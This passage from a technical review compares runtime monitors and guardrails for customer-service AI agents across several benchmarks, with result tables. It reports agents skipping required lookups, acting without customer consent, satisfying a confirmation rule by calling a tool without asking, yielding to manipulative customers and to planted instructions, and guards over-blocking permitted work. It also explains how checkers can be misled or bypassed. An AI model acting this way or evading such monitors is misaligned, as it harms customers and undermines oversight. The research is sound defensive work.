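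| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard more than doubled retail conformance, but utility fell by more than half, probably because it blocked many legitimate calls. It also missed some serious violations, such as looking up orders before authenticating the customer. AgentSpec failed to enforce some limits on flight cancellations but had slightly higher airline utility than Agent-C.

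With this model, Agent-C increased the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds, or about 44%. DynaGuard took 494 seconds and needed more memory, because it runs a second language model.

### ContrAgent on SOPBench

Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent on SOPBench, the benchmark of standard operating procedures, with 40 tasks in each of its seven domains. The agent ran on gemini-2.5-flash, an older model. They measured success on tasks the procedure permits and safety on tasks it forbids.

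| Setup | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The unguarded agent didn't receive the procedure, so its 32% safety score doesn't measure how often agents disobey rules they have read. The agent with the procedure in its prompt is a more useful comparison. It was nearly as safe as the agent with ContrAgent but refused many requests it should have fulfilled.

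The difference grew with the number of constraints in the procedure:

| Constraints | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, procedure in prompt | 87% | 62% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| Success, ContrAgent | 78% | 77% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
| Safety, unguarded | 79% | 44% | 29% | 10% | 0% |
| Safety, procedure in prompt | 100% | 98% | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| Safety, ContrAgent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

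With only one or two constraints, putting the procedure in the prompt was as safe as using ContrAgent and succeeded more often. A formal monitor seems most useful for long procedures, where the prompted agent became much too cautious.

ContrAgent also helps with weaker models. On gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while safety with ContrAgent stayed at 98%. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since blocking bad calls doesn't make the agent more capable.

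ContrAgent's median check took about 0.1 milliseconds on SOPBench, with 38 to 65 contracts loaded, and about 0.6 milliseconds on recordings from τ²-bench. Most of the 0.135 seconds added to each SOPBench task therefore probably comes from what the agent does after ContrAgent blocks an action.

The 98% safety score may not carry over to other tasks. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, but only 54.7% of the 95 unsafe runs from gemini-2.5-flash. The researchers attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover, because correcting the most influential fact the monitor reads raised overall detection by only 0.3 percentage points. The monitor falsely flagged less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

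SOPBench also supplies each procedure as a structured set of conditions, which the researchers compiled into contracts. A company would usually have to start from a written policy and could make mistakes translating it into contracts.

ContrAgent also did well on R-Judge, where it detected 87.0% of unsafe records and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules detected only 23.6%. Much of the difference may come from the rules, because Xiao and colleagues based their contracts on R-Judge's list of risk types.

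On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Its contracts used the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have, to help decide which recipients and other targets were legitimate for each task.

Two of the three researchers, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software. They have a stake in the results, but their code is public and others can repeat the tests.

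### LeanGuard on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on 278 τ²-bench tasks with five Qwen models, for 1,390 runs in each of three setups. In the first, the agent had no guard. In the second, LeanGuard refused forbidden calls without giving a reason, and in the third it also explained which rule the call broke. The formal policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools.

| Measure | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
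|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a forbidden call took effect | At least 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs flagged by a separate judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 28 unguarded runs contained at least 33 forbidden calls that executed and changed something. Before 17 of these calls, the agent had skipped a step, such as identifying the customer. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check consent in the unguarded recordings.

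LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded setups, but that count greatly overstates the harm it prevented. For example, 534 of the calls were attempts to use tools that belong to the agent's customer, such as phone settings. When unguarded agents made invalid calls of this kind, the calls changed nothing.

With explanations, the overall fall in task success was small enough to be due to chance. But retail success fell by 7.9 percentage points, while airline and telecom success each rose by about 2.5 points. In a repeat with Qwen3.5-4B and four runs per task, retail success fell by 11.9 points. One retail rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the drop in retail success.

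### LeanGuard on DTap

On the DTap security benchmark, LeanGuard reduced agents' success on benign tasks much more, from 53.1% to 12.5%. It also reduced the success of direct attacks, in which the user gives the malicious instruction, from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, in which the instruction comes from material the agent reads, success fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

The main reason is that Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. LeanGuard therefore had to block ordinary bookings, trades and emails along with the malicious ones. The researchers examined 1,918 benign cases that agents completed without the guard but failed with it:

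| LeanGuard's first intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| Denied a patient's registration in a medical task | 992 |
| Blocked a change that nobody had authorised | 810 |
| Stopped the call because of missing data, an unknown effect or a similar problem | 103 |
| None, so the difference was due to chance | 13 |

In telecom, where benign tasks rarely require the agent to change anything, benign success was 75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This suggests that the monitor itself does little to reduce benign success when the agent already has the permissions it needs.

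LeanGuard allowed almost no changes, legitimate or malicious, so the results don't show how well it would distinguish between them. In travel, finance and legal tasks, the success rates for direct attacks and benign tasks both fell to zero.

LeanGuard also can't stop harm in what the agent writes. In all 289 attack runs that still succeeded, the harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false statement about company policy or a manipulated diagnosis. LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything in those runs.

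### What 100% conformance means

A score of 100% conformance means that the agent broke none of the rules the developer encoded. Kamath and colleagues enforce these rules during a run, then check the finished trace against the same rules. They also prove that Agent-C accepts only compliant calls, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

Sankar and colleagues compared LeanGuard with two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, by counting runs in which a call that broke LeanGuard's rules took effect. This happened in 2.0% of runs without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 0% with LeanGuard. The researchers note that LeanGuard's zero "holds by construction". Neither ToolSafe nor Progent differed significantly from no guard, but neither was enforcing LeanGuard's exact rules.

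The scores without guardrails are more informative because they aren't guaranteed in advance. In ordinary airline runs without guardrails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke at least one encoded airline rule 30% of the time, even with the policy in its prompt.

An agent can also get a perfect conformance score because a rule is weak. In Agent-C's tests, the agent calls a tool named `action_confirmed` to record that the user approved an action, so it could call the tool without asking the user and still satisfy a rule that requires confirmation. An agent that refuses every request would conform perfectly too, so the score should be reported with a measure of completed tasks.

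To look for violations outside its formal rules, Sankar and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B judge each run against the benchmark's written policy. This judge still flagged 5.6% of runs with refusals alone and 6.5% with explanations. The flagged runs contained 182 suspect calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed:

| Why the judge flagged the call | Calls |
|---|---|
| It doubted the customer's consent, although LeanGuard had a matching confirmation | 71 |
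| It lacked facts that LeanGuard used, such as whether a phone was abroad | 37 |
| The agent transferred the customer to a human, which no formal rule covers | 23 |
| It objected to the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 23 |
| It doubted consent for an action that LeanGuard doesn't require the customer to confirm | 18 |
| Other actions with no formal rule | 5 |
| Read-only calls | 5 |

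The formal policy has no rule for 69 of these calls. Some of them concern the order of requests, which the benchmark's written policy doesn't regulate either. The other 46 may reveal real omissions. In an audit, the researchers found several requirements they had not encoded, including a limit on the total data a customer can add and a duty to collect every item before starting an exchange.

The judge can make mistakes, and the same model ran one of the agents, so it graded some of its own output. The 5.6% and 6.5% figures are therefore rough indications of what formal rules miss, not reliable violation rates.

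### Correct outcomes after broken procedures

The same trace checks can evaluate agents that have no guard, and they catch skipped steps that the scoring in τ-bench and τ²-bench misses.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies runs that ended correctly even though the agent had not looked up the information it needed. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight and claims to have booked it that morning. The agent cancels it without checking the booking time. The result is correct if the customer is telling the truth, but the agent would also have cancelled the flight for a customer who was lying.

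Their method works like this:

1. For each mutating call, a program runs the guard code that ToolGuard generated from the policy.
2. When the guard needs a lookup, the program searches the earlier trace for that lookup or another that returned the same information.
3. If it finds neither and the run ended in the correct state, the run counts as a near miss.

The researchers ran six models on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks, with 200 runs per model. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of runs with a mutating call were near misses. GPT5-chat had the lowest rate of outright policy violations but the highest rate of near misses, at 17 of 98 such runs, so a model that violates policy less often can still be relying more on luck.

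The most common omission was failing to check a flight's status before moving a customer onto it. The researchers added a dedicated tool for this check to the benchmark, but they also accepted a flight search that returned the same information.

The measurement depends heavily on the search program. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of the cases it flagged were false positives.

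In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang and colleagues later applied a similar test to individual calls. In successful runs by an unguarded agent, 25.4% of airline changes and 47.6% of retail changes were made without a required lookup.

Other trace checks cover a wider range of rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then judge recorded runs against them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation.

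This figure makes the agent look more dangerous than the evidence supports. Across all 140 Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The policy forbids this, but it often has no effect on the outcome. Skipping authentication is much more serious, and AgentPex found seven cases of it, all by o4-mini. These models are no longer current. A language model made the judgements, and the researchers found no false alarms in the 13 reports they checked by hand.

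Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with fixed rules. They used ContrAgent to check 4,464 recorded τ²-bench runs against 37 policy rules and calculated a joint score, the share of tasks for which all four attempts reached the correct outcome and broke no rule. In each cell below, the ordinary pass^4 comes first and the joint score second:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
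| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% / 0% | 36.0% / 0% | 25.4% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% / 46.5% | 40.0% / 28.0% | 19.3% / 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6% / 13.2% | 26.0% / 14.0% | 17.5% / 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% / 41.2% | 38.0% / 30.0% | 26.3% / 12.3% |

Claude 3.7's zeros come almost entirely from the rule against combining text with a tool call, which it broke in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, its joint scores rise to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. The retail score then nearly matches its ordinary pass^4, but a 10-point gap remains in airline.

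Readers can therefore learn little about risk from a single joint score unless the report also lists which rules the agent broke. In 46% of o4-mini's successful telecom runs, for instance, the agent acted before looking up the customer's data usage, which could easily lead to a wrong decision.

More recent models also skip checks. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which an agent on GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two airline reservations without checking whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. It had also upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The benchmark gave the run full credit. Skipping the check was a clear lapse, but the upgrade is more debatable because the final database matched the benchmark's expected answer. The unguarded agent violated Soteria's formal rules 29 times across 50 airline tasks.

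### What happens after a block

A block prevents a violation, but the customer may still need help with a legitimate request. Sankar and colleagues compared LeanGuard's bare refusals with refusals that identify the broken rule and suggest what to do next:

| Result over all five models | Refusal only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Denials followed by the same forbidden call | 30% | 22% |
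| Denied actions later completed properly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

Explaining denials to agents reduced pointless retries and helped them recover more often. Recovery was still rare, partly because some denied actions should never go ahead. In 344 of 1,613 denials, the policy forbade the action outright or the agent had already done it. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

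The wording of an explanation affects how the agent responds. In Kang and colleagues' *POLICYGUARD* tests, ToolGuard's fixed error messages led to blind retries, while messages that named the missing step usually led to a correction in one turn. But agents don't always act on a clear message. In ContrAgent's healthcare tests, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent received the explanation and could have tried again, but didn't.

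When Agent-C ran on Qwen3-8B and regenerated only the faulty part of a call, retail utility was 42.1%, compared with 36.5% when it sent the whole prompt again. Conformance was 100% with both methods. Regenerating only the faulty part also used up to 40% fewer input tokens, but Agent-C can't do this with commercial models.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard's repair search, which computes a permitted call without using a language model, on the 1,613 recorded denials. Only 252 resulted from a wrong argument, the kind of error that editing the call can fix. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of them, in a median of two milliseconds. Of these alternatives, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

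The agents never received these repairs, so the test doesn't show whether they would help. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The difference is promising, but the agents may have found the fix more often in easier tasks.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that makes such corrections while the agent runs. When it blocks a call, it returns either a step the agent must take first or corrected arguments. For models that expose their word probabilities, it can also make the words of a useful call more likely and rule out those of a forbidden one.

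## Language models that check a call against the whole conversation

Formal monitors need another program to turn the conversation into events. A language model can read the conversation directly and compare a proposed call with the written policy, but its verdict depends on how accurately it interprets the text.

### How PolicyGuard checks a call

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues describe in *POLICYGUARD*, puts a second model between the agent and its tools. Suppose the shop's agent requests the $40 refund before the customer has agreed to it:

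1. The software holds the call, because a refund is a mutating call. Lookups go straight to the tool.
2. The checker receives the proposed call, the written policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation with its earlier tool calls and results. The software shortens any message longer than 1,500 characters.
3. The checker marks each requirement on the list as met or not met. Here the customer's identity is met and the confirmation is not.
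4. The checker then gives a verdict. If it passes the call, the tool runs. If it blocks the call, the agent receives one to three sentences about what is missing, such as a reminder to ask whether the customer wants $40 back on the card.
5. The agent asks, the customer agrees, and the agent requests the refund again. This starts a new check.

GPT-5.4 wrote the checklists from the policy, and a language model then reviewed them. The researchers compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that the checklists stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly, stated eight partly and omitted one. The omitted rule forbids changing cabin class once the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklists also contained a wrong baggage allowance and a few requirements that aren't in the policy.

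For this reason, the checker bases its decision on the written policy and uses the checklist as a guide, so an unmet item doesn't automatically block a call. A version without the policy text, in which any unmet item did block the call, blocked 60.1% of calls, compared with 44.1% for the original.

### Results for three agents

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. In 24 of them the agent should refuse a forbidden request, and in the other 26 it has to make a change. The checker always ran on the same model as the agent, so a stronger model couldn't rescue a weaker one. ToolGuard's guards received no chat history in this comparison. The three middle columns give pass^4:

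| Agent and guard | All tasks | Refusal tasks | Action tasks | Proposed changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no guard | 46.0% | 75.0% | 19.2% | |
| GPT-5.4, ToolGuard | 52.0% | 87.5% | 19.2% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no guard | 72.0% | 95.8% | 50.0% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard | 58.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PolicyGuard | 78.0% | 100% | 57.7% | 37.1% |
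| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no guard | 48.0% | 75.0% | 23.1% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ToolGuard | 44.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PolicyGuard | 60.0% | 100% | 23.1% | 57.8% |

PolicyGuard had the highest overall score with all three agents, and each handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in all four attempts when guarded by it. ToolGuard made two of the agents less reliable overall because it stopped many changes that the policy allowed. Newer models have since replaced the three used as agents.

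Most of PolicyGuard's gain came from refusal tasks. Across the three agents, it turned 13 failed refusal tasks into successes and lost none. On action tasks, it gained seven and lost five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim that PolicyGuard prevents violations without reducing completed work, but not the claim that it helps agents complete more.

PolicyGuard blocked between 36% and 55% of the changes that agents proposed in action tasks. Many of those blocks were probably right, since the agent could have skipped a step and then gone back to it, so the block rate shouldn't be read as an error rate. The contrast is clearer on refusal tasks with one agent, Gemini, where ToolGuard let through 11 of 16 proposed changes and PolicyGuard let through 1 of 19.

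A cheaper alternative is to have the agent review its own call. When GPT-5.4 did this with the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 was 50%, compared with 58% under the separate checker. The researchers tried only one model and one wording of the self-review.

PolicyGuard made almost no difference on retail and telecom tasks. With GPT-5.4, pass^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, which is one extra task out of 114 in each. Without its checklist, the checker did worse than no guard, scoring 54.4% in retail and 14.9% in telecom. A checker needs access to the whole conversation to enforce some rules, but that access isn't enough to make it useful.

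### Taking the dialogue away

In the test mentioned earlier, Kang and colleagues removed every message between the customer and the agent from the checker's input. They used the version without a checklist, with GPT-5.4 in both roles. The table counts individual runs:

| What the checker received | Successful runs on refusal tasks | Successful runs on action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, tool calls, results and dialogue | 92 of 96 | 27 of 104 |
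| Policy, tool calls and results | 95 of 96 | 0 of 104 |

Without the dialogue, the checker never found evidence that a customer had agreed to anything, so it blocked every change. Refusals improved slightly because the agent could no longer make any changes, including forbidden ones. A test made up only of forbidden requests would have ranked this useless checker above the better one.

How a guard fails depends on what it does about a requirement it can't check. If it ignores the requirement, it misses violations, as a list of permitted calls would. If it treats the requirement as unmet, it blocks customers who have already said yes.

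Supplying the dialogue didn't eliminate the over-blocking. An unguarded GPT-5.4 agent succeeded in about 45 of the 104 action runs, compared with the 27 in the table. The full version of PolicyGuard, with its checklist, raised the number to about 46.

### Mistakes with the full conversation

Kang and colleagues examined the two changes that PolicyGuard wrongly allowed on refusal tasks. In one, the checker accepted the agent's statement that a gift card with $200 on it would cover a $192 fare difference, but the airline's tool rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In the other, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The tools prevented any harm, but the checker had treated the agent's own statements as evidence. Claude Code's classifier avoids this by leaving out the agent's messages, but this also removes the offers that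 customers reply to.

Some of the wrong blocks resemble the mistakes a keyword list would make. A customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini checker rejected this because it wasn't the literal response "yes". The unguarded agent completed that task in all four attempts, but with PolicyGuard it succeeded only once. In another case, the checker required a formal offer of travel insurance after the customer had declined it.

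PolicyGuard also let through some changes that the agent made after skipping a required lookup. On action tasks, it reduced the share of such changes from 14.7% to 4.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% with GPT-5.4.

### When the first breach is not a tool call

PolicyGuard runs only when the agent proposes a mutating call. In *POLICYGUIDE* (August 2026), Kang and colleagues argue that this can be too late. A telecom agent might tell a customer to reset the phone's network settings without first checking whether the settings are wrong. PolicyGuard doesn't check this instruction because the agent only sends a message and the customer makes the change.

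To make the argument precise, they define a first deviation as a step by the agent before which the session could still comply and after which it can't, however it continues. A perfect checker that can stop any step it inspects keeps every session compliant if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation.

If the checker inspects every step that could be the first deviation from a compliant path, it stops the session from ever leaving one. If it skips even one of these steps, the agent can take that step, and nothing later can make the session compliant again. A checker that inspects only mutating calls is therefore sufficient only if every possible first deviation is a mutating call.

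A skipped question is not always a deviation in this sense. An agent that forgot to offer insurance can still do so before it books the flight, so a check at the booking call is early enough to send the agent back to ask. The argument applies when the policy fixes the order of the conversation itself, as in telecom troubleshooting, or requires a step after a change, such as verifying that a bill is paid.

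PolicyGuide, the system they propose, works like this:

1. Before the agent goes into service, GPT-5.4 converts the policy into a workflow graph, a map of the required steps and the conditions for moving between them. The researchers checked the graphs by hand.
2. After each customer message, and before the agent replies, a checker reads the conversation, the policy, the graph and a stored record of how far each request has progressed.
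3. The checker moves each request past the steps the conversation has satisfied and stops at the first one it hasn't.
4. The software saves the new position and tells the agent what to do next.
5. If the agent proposes a change that the workflow hasn't yet authorized, the software removes the call and runs the checker again.

PolicyGuide's gate is advisory. After it stops one unauthorized change, it switches off until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call will succeed. The system also lets the agent continue if the checker fails with an error. Its designers acknowledge that PolicyGuide doesn't meet the condition in their theorem, because the agent can take several steps between two customer messages.

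The results with GPT-5.4, again as pass^4, differ greatly by domain:

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's gain over PolicyGuard is large enough to rule out chance only in telecom. More than half of the telecom requirements fix the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. On airline refusal tasks, PolicyGuide scored 91.7%, below PolicyGuard's 100%.

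Most of the telecom gain came from tasks that required the agent to fix something. Pass^4 on those 71 tasks was 4.2% without a guard, 2.8% with PolicyGuard and 54.9% with PolicyGuide. This result is stronger evidence that step-by-step guidance helps an agent complete a long repair than that it stops forbidden actions.

The graph and the outside checker both contributed. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the unguided agent's pass^4 was 25%. Putting the graph in the agent's own instructions raised it to 32.5%, and an outside checker with the policy text but no graph raised it to 35%. The full system reached 67.5%.

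τ²-bench scores the outcome, not the order of the steps, so two of the researchers also wrote a list of required telecom steps. They counted runs that reached the right outcome and followed every applicable step in order. Of 160 runs in each setup, 28 did so without a guard, 21 with PolicyGuard and 90 with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide still fell short in more than four runs out of ten, on a standard that its own designers wrote.

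### Customers who want something forbidden

Most τ²-bench customers cooperate, unlike the manipulative ones in TACT-Bench. Hashemi Rad and colleagues used TACT-Bench to compare two defences on six models. Tool-Guard, the hand-written version of ToolGuard described earlier, doesn't use the dialogue. Policy-Guard, their version of PolicyGuard, reads the policy, the whole conversation and a hand-written checklist.

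| Average over six models | No defence | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under attack | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Combined refusal-and-usefulness score | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

Failures fell by 8.35 percentage points with Tool-Guard and 9.41 with Policy-Guard, but the agents still failed in roughly three cases out of ten with either defence. The benchmark has only 17 basic scenarios, so the gap of about one point is weak evidence that Policy-Guard resists manipulation better.

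The failure rate includes more than violations. A run fails if the agent calls a forbidden tool, or if the final database differs from the annotated safe outcome. In some tasks, the customer eventually drops the forbidden request and asks for something the policy allows. An agent that also refuses the allowed request fails, even though it has broken no prohibition.

The combined score measures usefulness more directly. An agent gets credit for an attack case only if it explicitly refuses the forbidden request and ends in the safe state. The credit equals the share of matched legitimate tasks the agent completes in separate sessions. An agent that handles an attack safely but completes only one of two matched tasks gets half the credit.

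Tool-Guard raised this score by 8.56 points overall and helped every model, while Policy-Guard raised it by only 2.03 points and slightly hurt Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Policy-Guard's requests for unnecessary evidence, as in the refund approval case described earlier, may explain part of the gap. The benchmark also suits hand-written rules because its shop records many approvals and account details in the database. A company whose approvals exist only in chat messages would probably benefit less from Tool-Guard.

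When the customer first completed a friendly, legitimate and unrelated task in the same conversation, the agents' average failure rate under attack rose from 39.3% to 56.3%. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because two models failed in 39.9% of cases in long conversations without the friendly task, compared with 57.2% with it. Resending the policy before the attack did not help in a test on two models.

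Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust built up during the first task. Their defence results, which come from conversations without that task, don't show whether a checker that reads the friendly part also becomes more lenient. A formal monitor is less exposed to this problem because it keeps only the events its rules mention.

### Monitors trained on recorded conversations

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide give instructions to general-purpose models. Other researchers train smaller monitoring models, which can run faster and learn when to raise an alarm.

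In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained monitors with four billion and eight billion parameters. Before each step, the monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. The training data consist of recorded runs and cases that language models wrote to cover rarer violations. In each unsafe run, GPT-5.6 Luna marked the first visible sign of risk, the violation, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm.

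These marks determine the reward during training. Before the first sign of risk, the monitor earns a reward only for letting the agent continue. Between that sign and the violation, asking earns more than stopping. At the last preventable step, only stopping earns a reward. The monitor also learns from its false alarms by writing rules that explain why an action that looked risky was safe.

Gu and colleagues tested it on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks:

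| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard, an earlier trained monitor | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with instructions only | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions only | 18.0% | 17.5% |

The training helped, but the two larger general-purpose models still offered a better balance. The smaller StepSafe monitor also fired on 20% of benign runs, which is high for ordinary use. If 2% of runs were unsafe, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

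The timing results are more encouraging. Across 1,260 unsafe runs, the larger monitor first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of cases, intervened earlier in about 60% and missed 10.9%. For the smaller monitor, 29.7% of first interventions came at that step, 29.4% one step before it and 19.5% earlier still. An early intervention may be a timely warning or a false alarm about a harmless step in a run that later turned harmful.

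In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) present TrajSafe, a monitor for ordinary chat without tools. It is meant to catch harmful projects that a user spreads over several messages. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful material for 9.9% of such projects when the simulated user asked for everything at once, and for 86.4% when the user asked in stages.

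The monitor is a model with three billion parameters that reads each new message along with the conversation. It can stay silent, or it can tell the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, limit its answer, redirect the conversation or refuse. Its training rewards safe outcomes and silence in harmless conversations, and allows one or two interventions in harmful ones without penalty. The tests used 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios:

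| Assistant | Harmful conversations, without and with TrajSafe | Wrongly refused harmless requests, without and with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% / 9.9% | 8.9% / 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% / 0.8% | 21.2% / 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% / 0.8% | 12.3% / 15.1% |

With Llama, TrajSafe intervened in 40% of the turns in harmful conversations and 5% of the turns in harmless ones. Guo and colleagues don't measure whether its first intervention came before the harmful answer. They acknowledge that simulated users can't represent the full variety of real attackers, and that their tests exclude tool use and projects spread over several sessions. The assistants they tested are small or older models, so the reductions may not hold for current ones.

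TACIT (Jiao and Anderson, 2026, *Agent Safety from Within*) uses a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers the model computes from text before it produces any words. Jiao and Anderson run a complete trajectory through an unmodified model, take the internal states from its layers and train a small classifier on them to label the run safe or unsafe. The states come from the monitor's own model, so TACIT also works for agents whose internals are secret.

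They do this because a guard model's internal states can contain a distinction that its answer doesn't reflect. They tested three guard models on pairs of runs with the same messages and final call, where only the description of the called tool differed. The guards' own scores ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance, but a direction estimated from their internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

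Jiao and Anderson report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs. F1 combines the share of correct labels with the share of cases found, and 100 is perfect. Across six benchmarks, TACIT scored up to 86.2 and the best open guard scored 62.3. But when they left each benchmark out of the training data, TACIT fell to 65.7 and the guard scored 61.1, so most of TACIT's advantage came from training on similar data. The trained detectors in Abbasi and colleagues' tests had a similar weakness and failed on new benchmarks.

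TACIT takes only 40 milliseconds per verdict, but Jiao and Anderson tested it on complete runs, so their results don't show when it would raise an alarm or whether it could stop an agent before harm occurs.

A complete log can still help with cleanup. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to mark where a planted instruction entered a run and which later steps served the attacker. It identified the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked runs in AgentDrift, although those synthetic runs all come from one generator. DriftNet also can't block a call, because it reads the log after the agent has acted.

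### Compared with formal monitors

A formal check is much faster than a language model's. ContrAgent's median check on SOPBench took about 0.1 milliseconds, while PolicyGuard's took 7.9 seconds with GPT-5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PolicyGuard added 13 to 45 seconds to an average airline task. A customer may accept that delay before a booking, but it would seriously slow an agent that makes hundreds of changes an hour.

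PolicyGuard costs roughly one cent per airline task. PolicyGuide's checker runs after every customer message and costs 34 to 56 cents per task, and conversations take about 5.5 times as long. Using a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, as PolicyGuard's checker reduced the median check time to 2.6 seconds, but airline pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%.

The cost of using a guard includes the retries it causes as well as the check itself. ToolGuard's generated code needs no language model at run time, but the Claude Sonnet 4.6 tests cost $58.76 with ToolGuard and $50.26 with PolicyGuard. ToolGuard's blocks often led to the blind retries described earlier, and every retry used the agent's model.

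Formal monitors are also more repeatable. Given the same events, rules and stored state, ContrAgent returns the same verdict, and a developer can trace it to a formula. PolicyGuard runs its checker at temperature 0, so the model outputs its most likely next word each time. This reduces random variation, but rewording a customer's message can still change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same. A developer can read the checker's explanation but can't prove what verdict it will give on new wording.

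Persuasive text can't change how a formula is evaluated, but the program that supplies the formula's events can accept false ones, as it did with the planted lines in Kekatos and colleagues' known-payee tests. A language-model checker can be misled more directly because it reads the persuasive text itself. When Kang and colleagues added misleading statements to the 24 airline refusal tasks, PolicyGuard's pass^4 fell from 100% to between 87.5% and 95.8%, depending on the kind of statement. The unguarded agent scored between 66.7% and 75.0% in those tests.

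PolicyGuard's instruction to believe tool results rather than customers doesn't cover text that an outsider has planted in a tool result. Kang and colleagues tested one kind of planted text and found no case where it directly caused the checker to allow a call. They describe this resistance as specific to the text they used.

### Combining the two

Kang and colleagues suggest adding formal monitors at the point where PolicyGuard holds a call, but they didn't test the combination. A sensible split would have the formal monitor check every condition it can from tool calls and reliable records, and the language model judge only questions about meaning.

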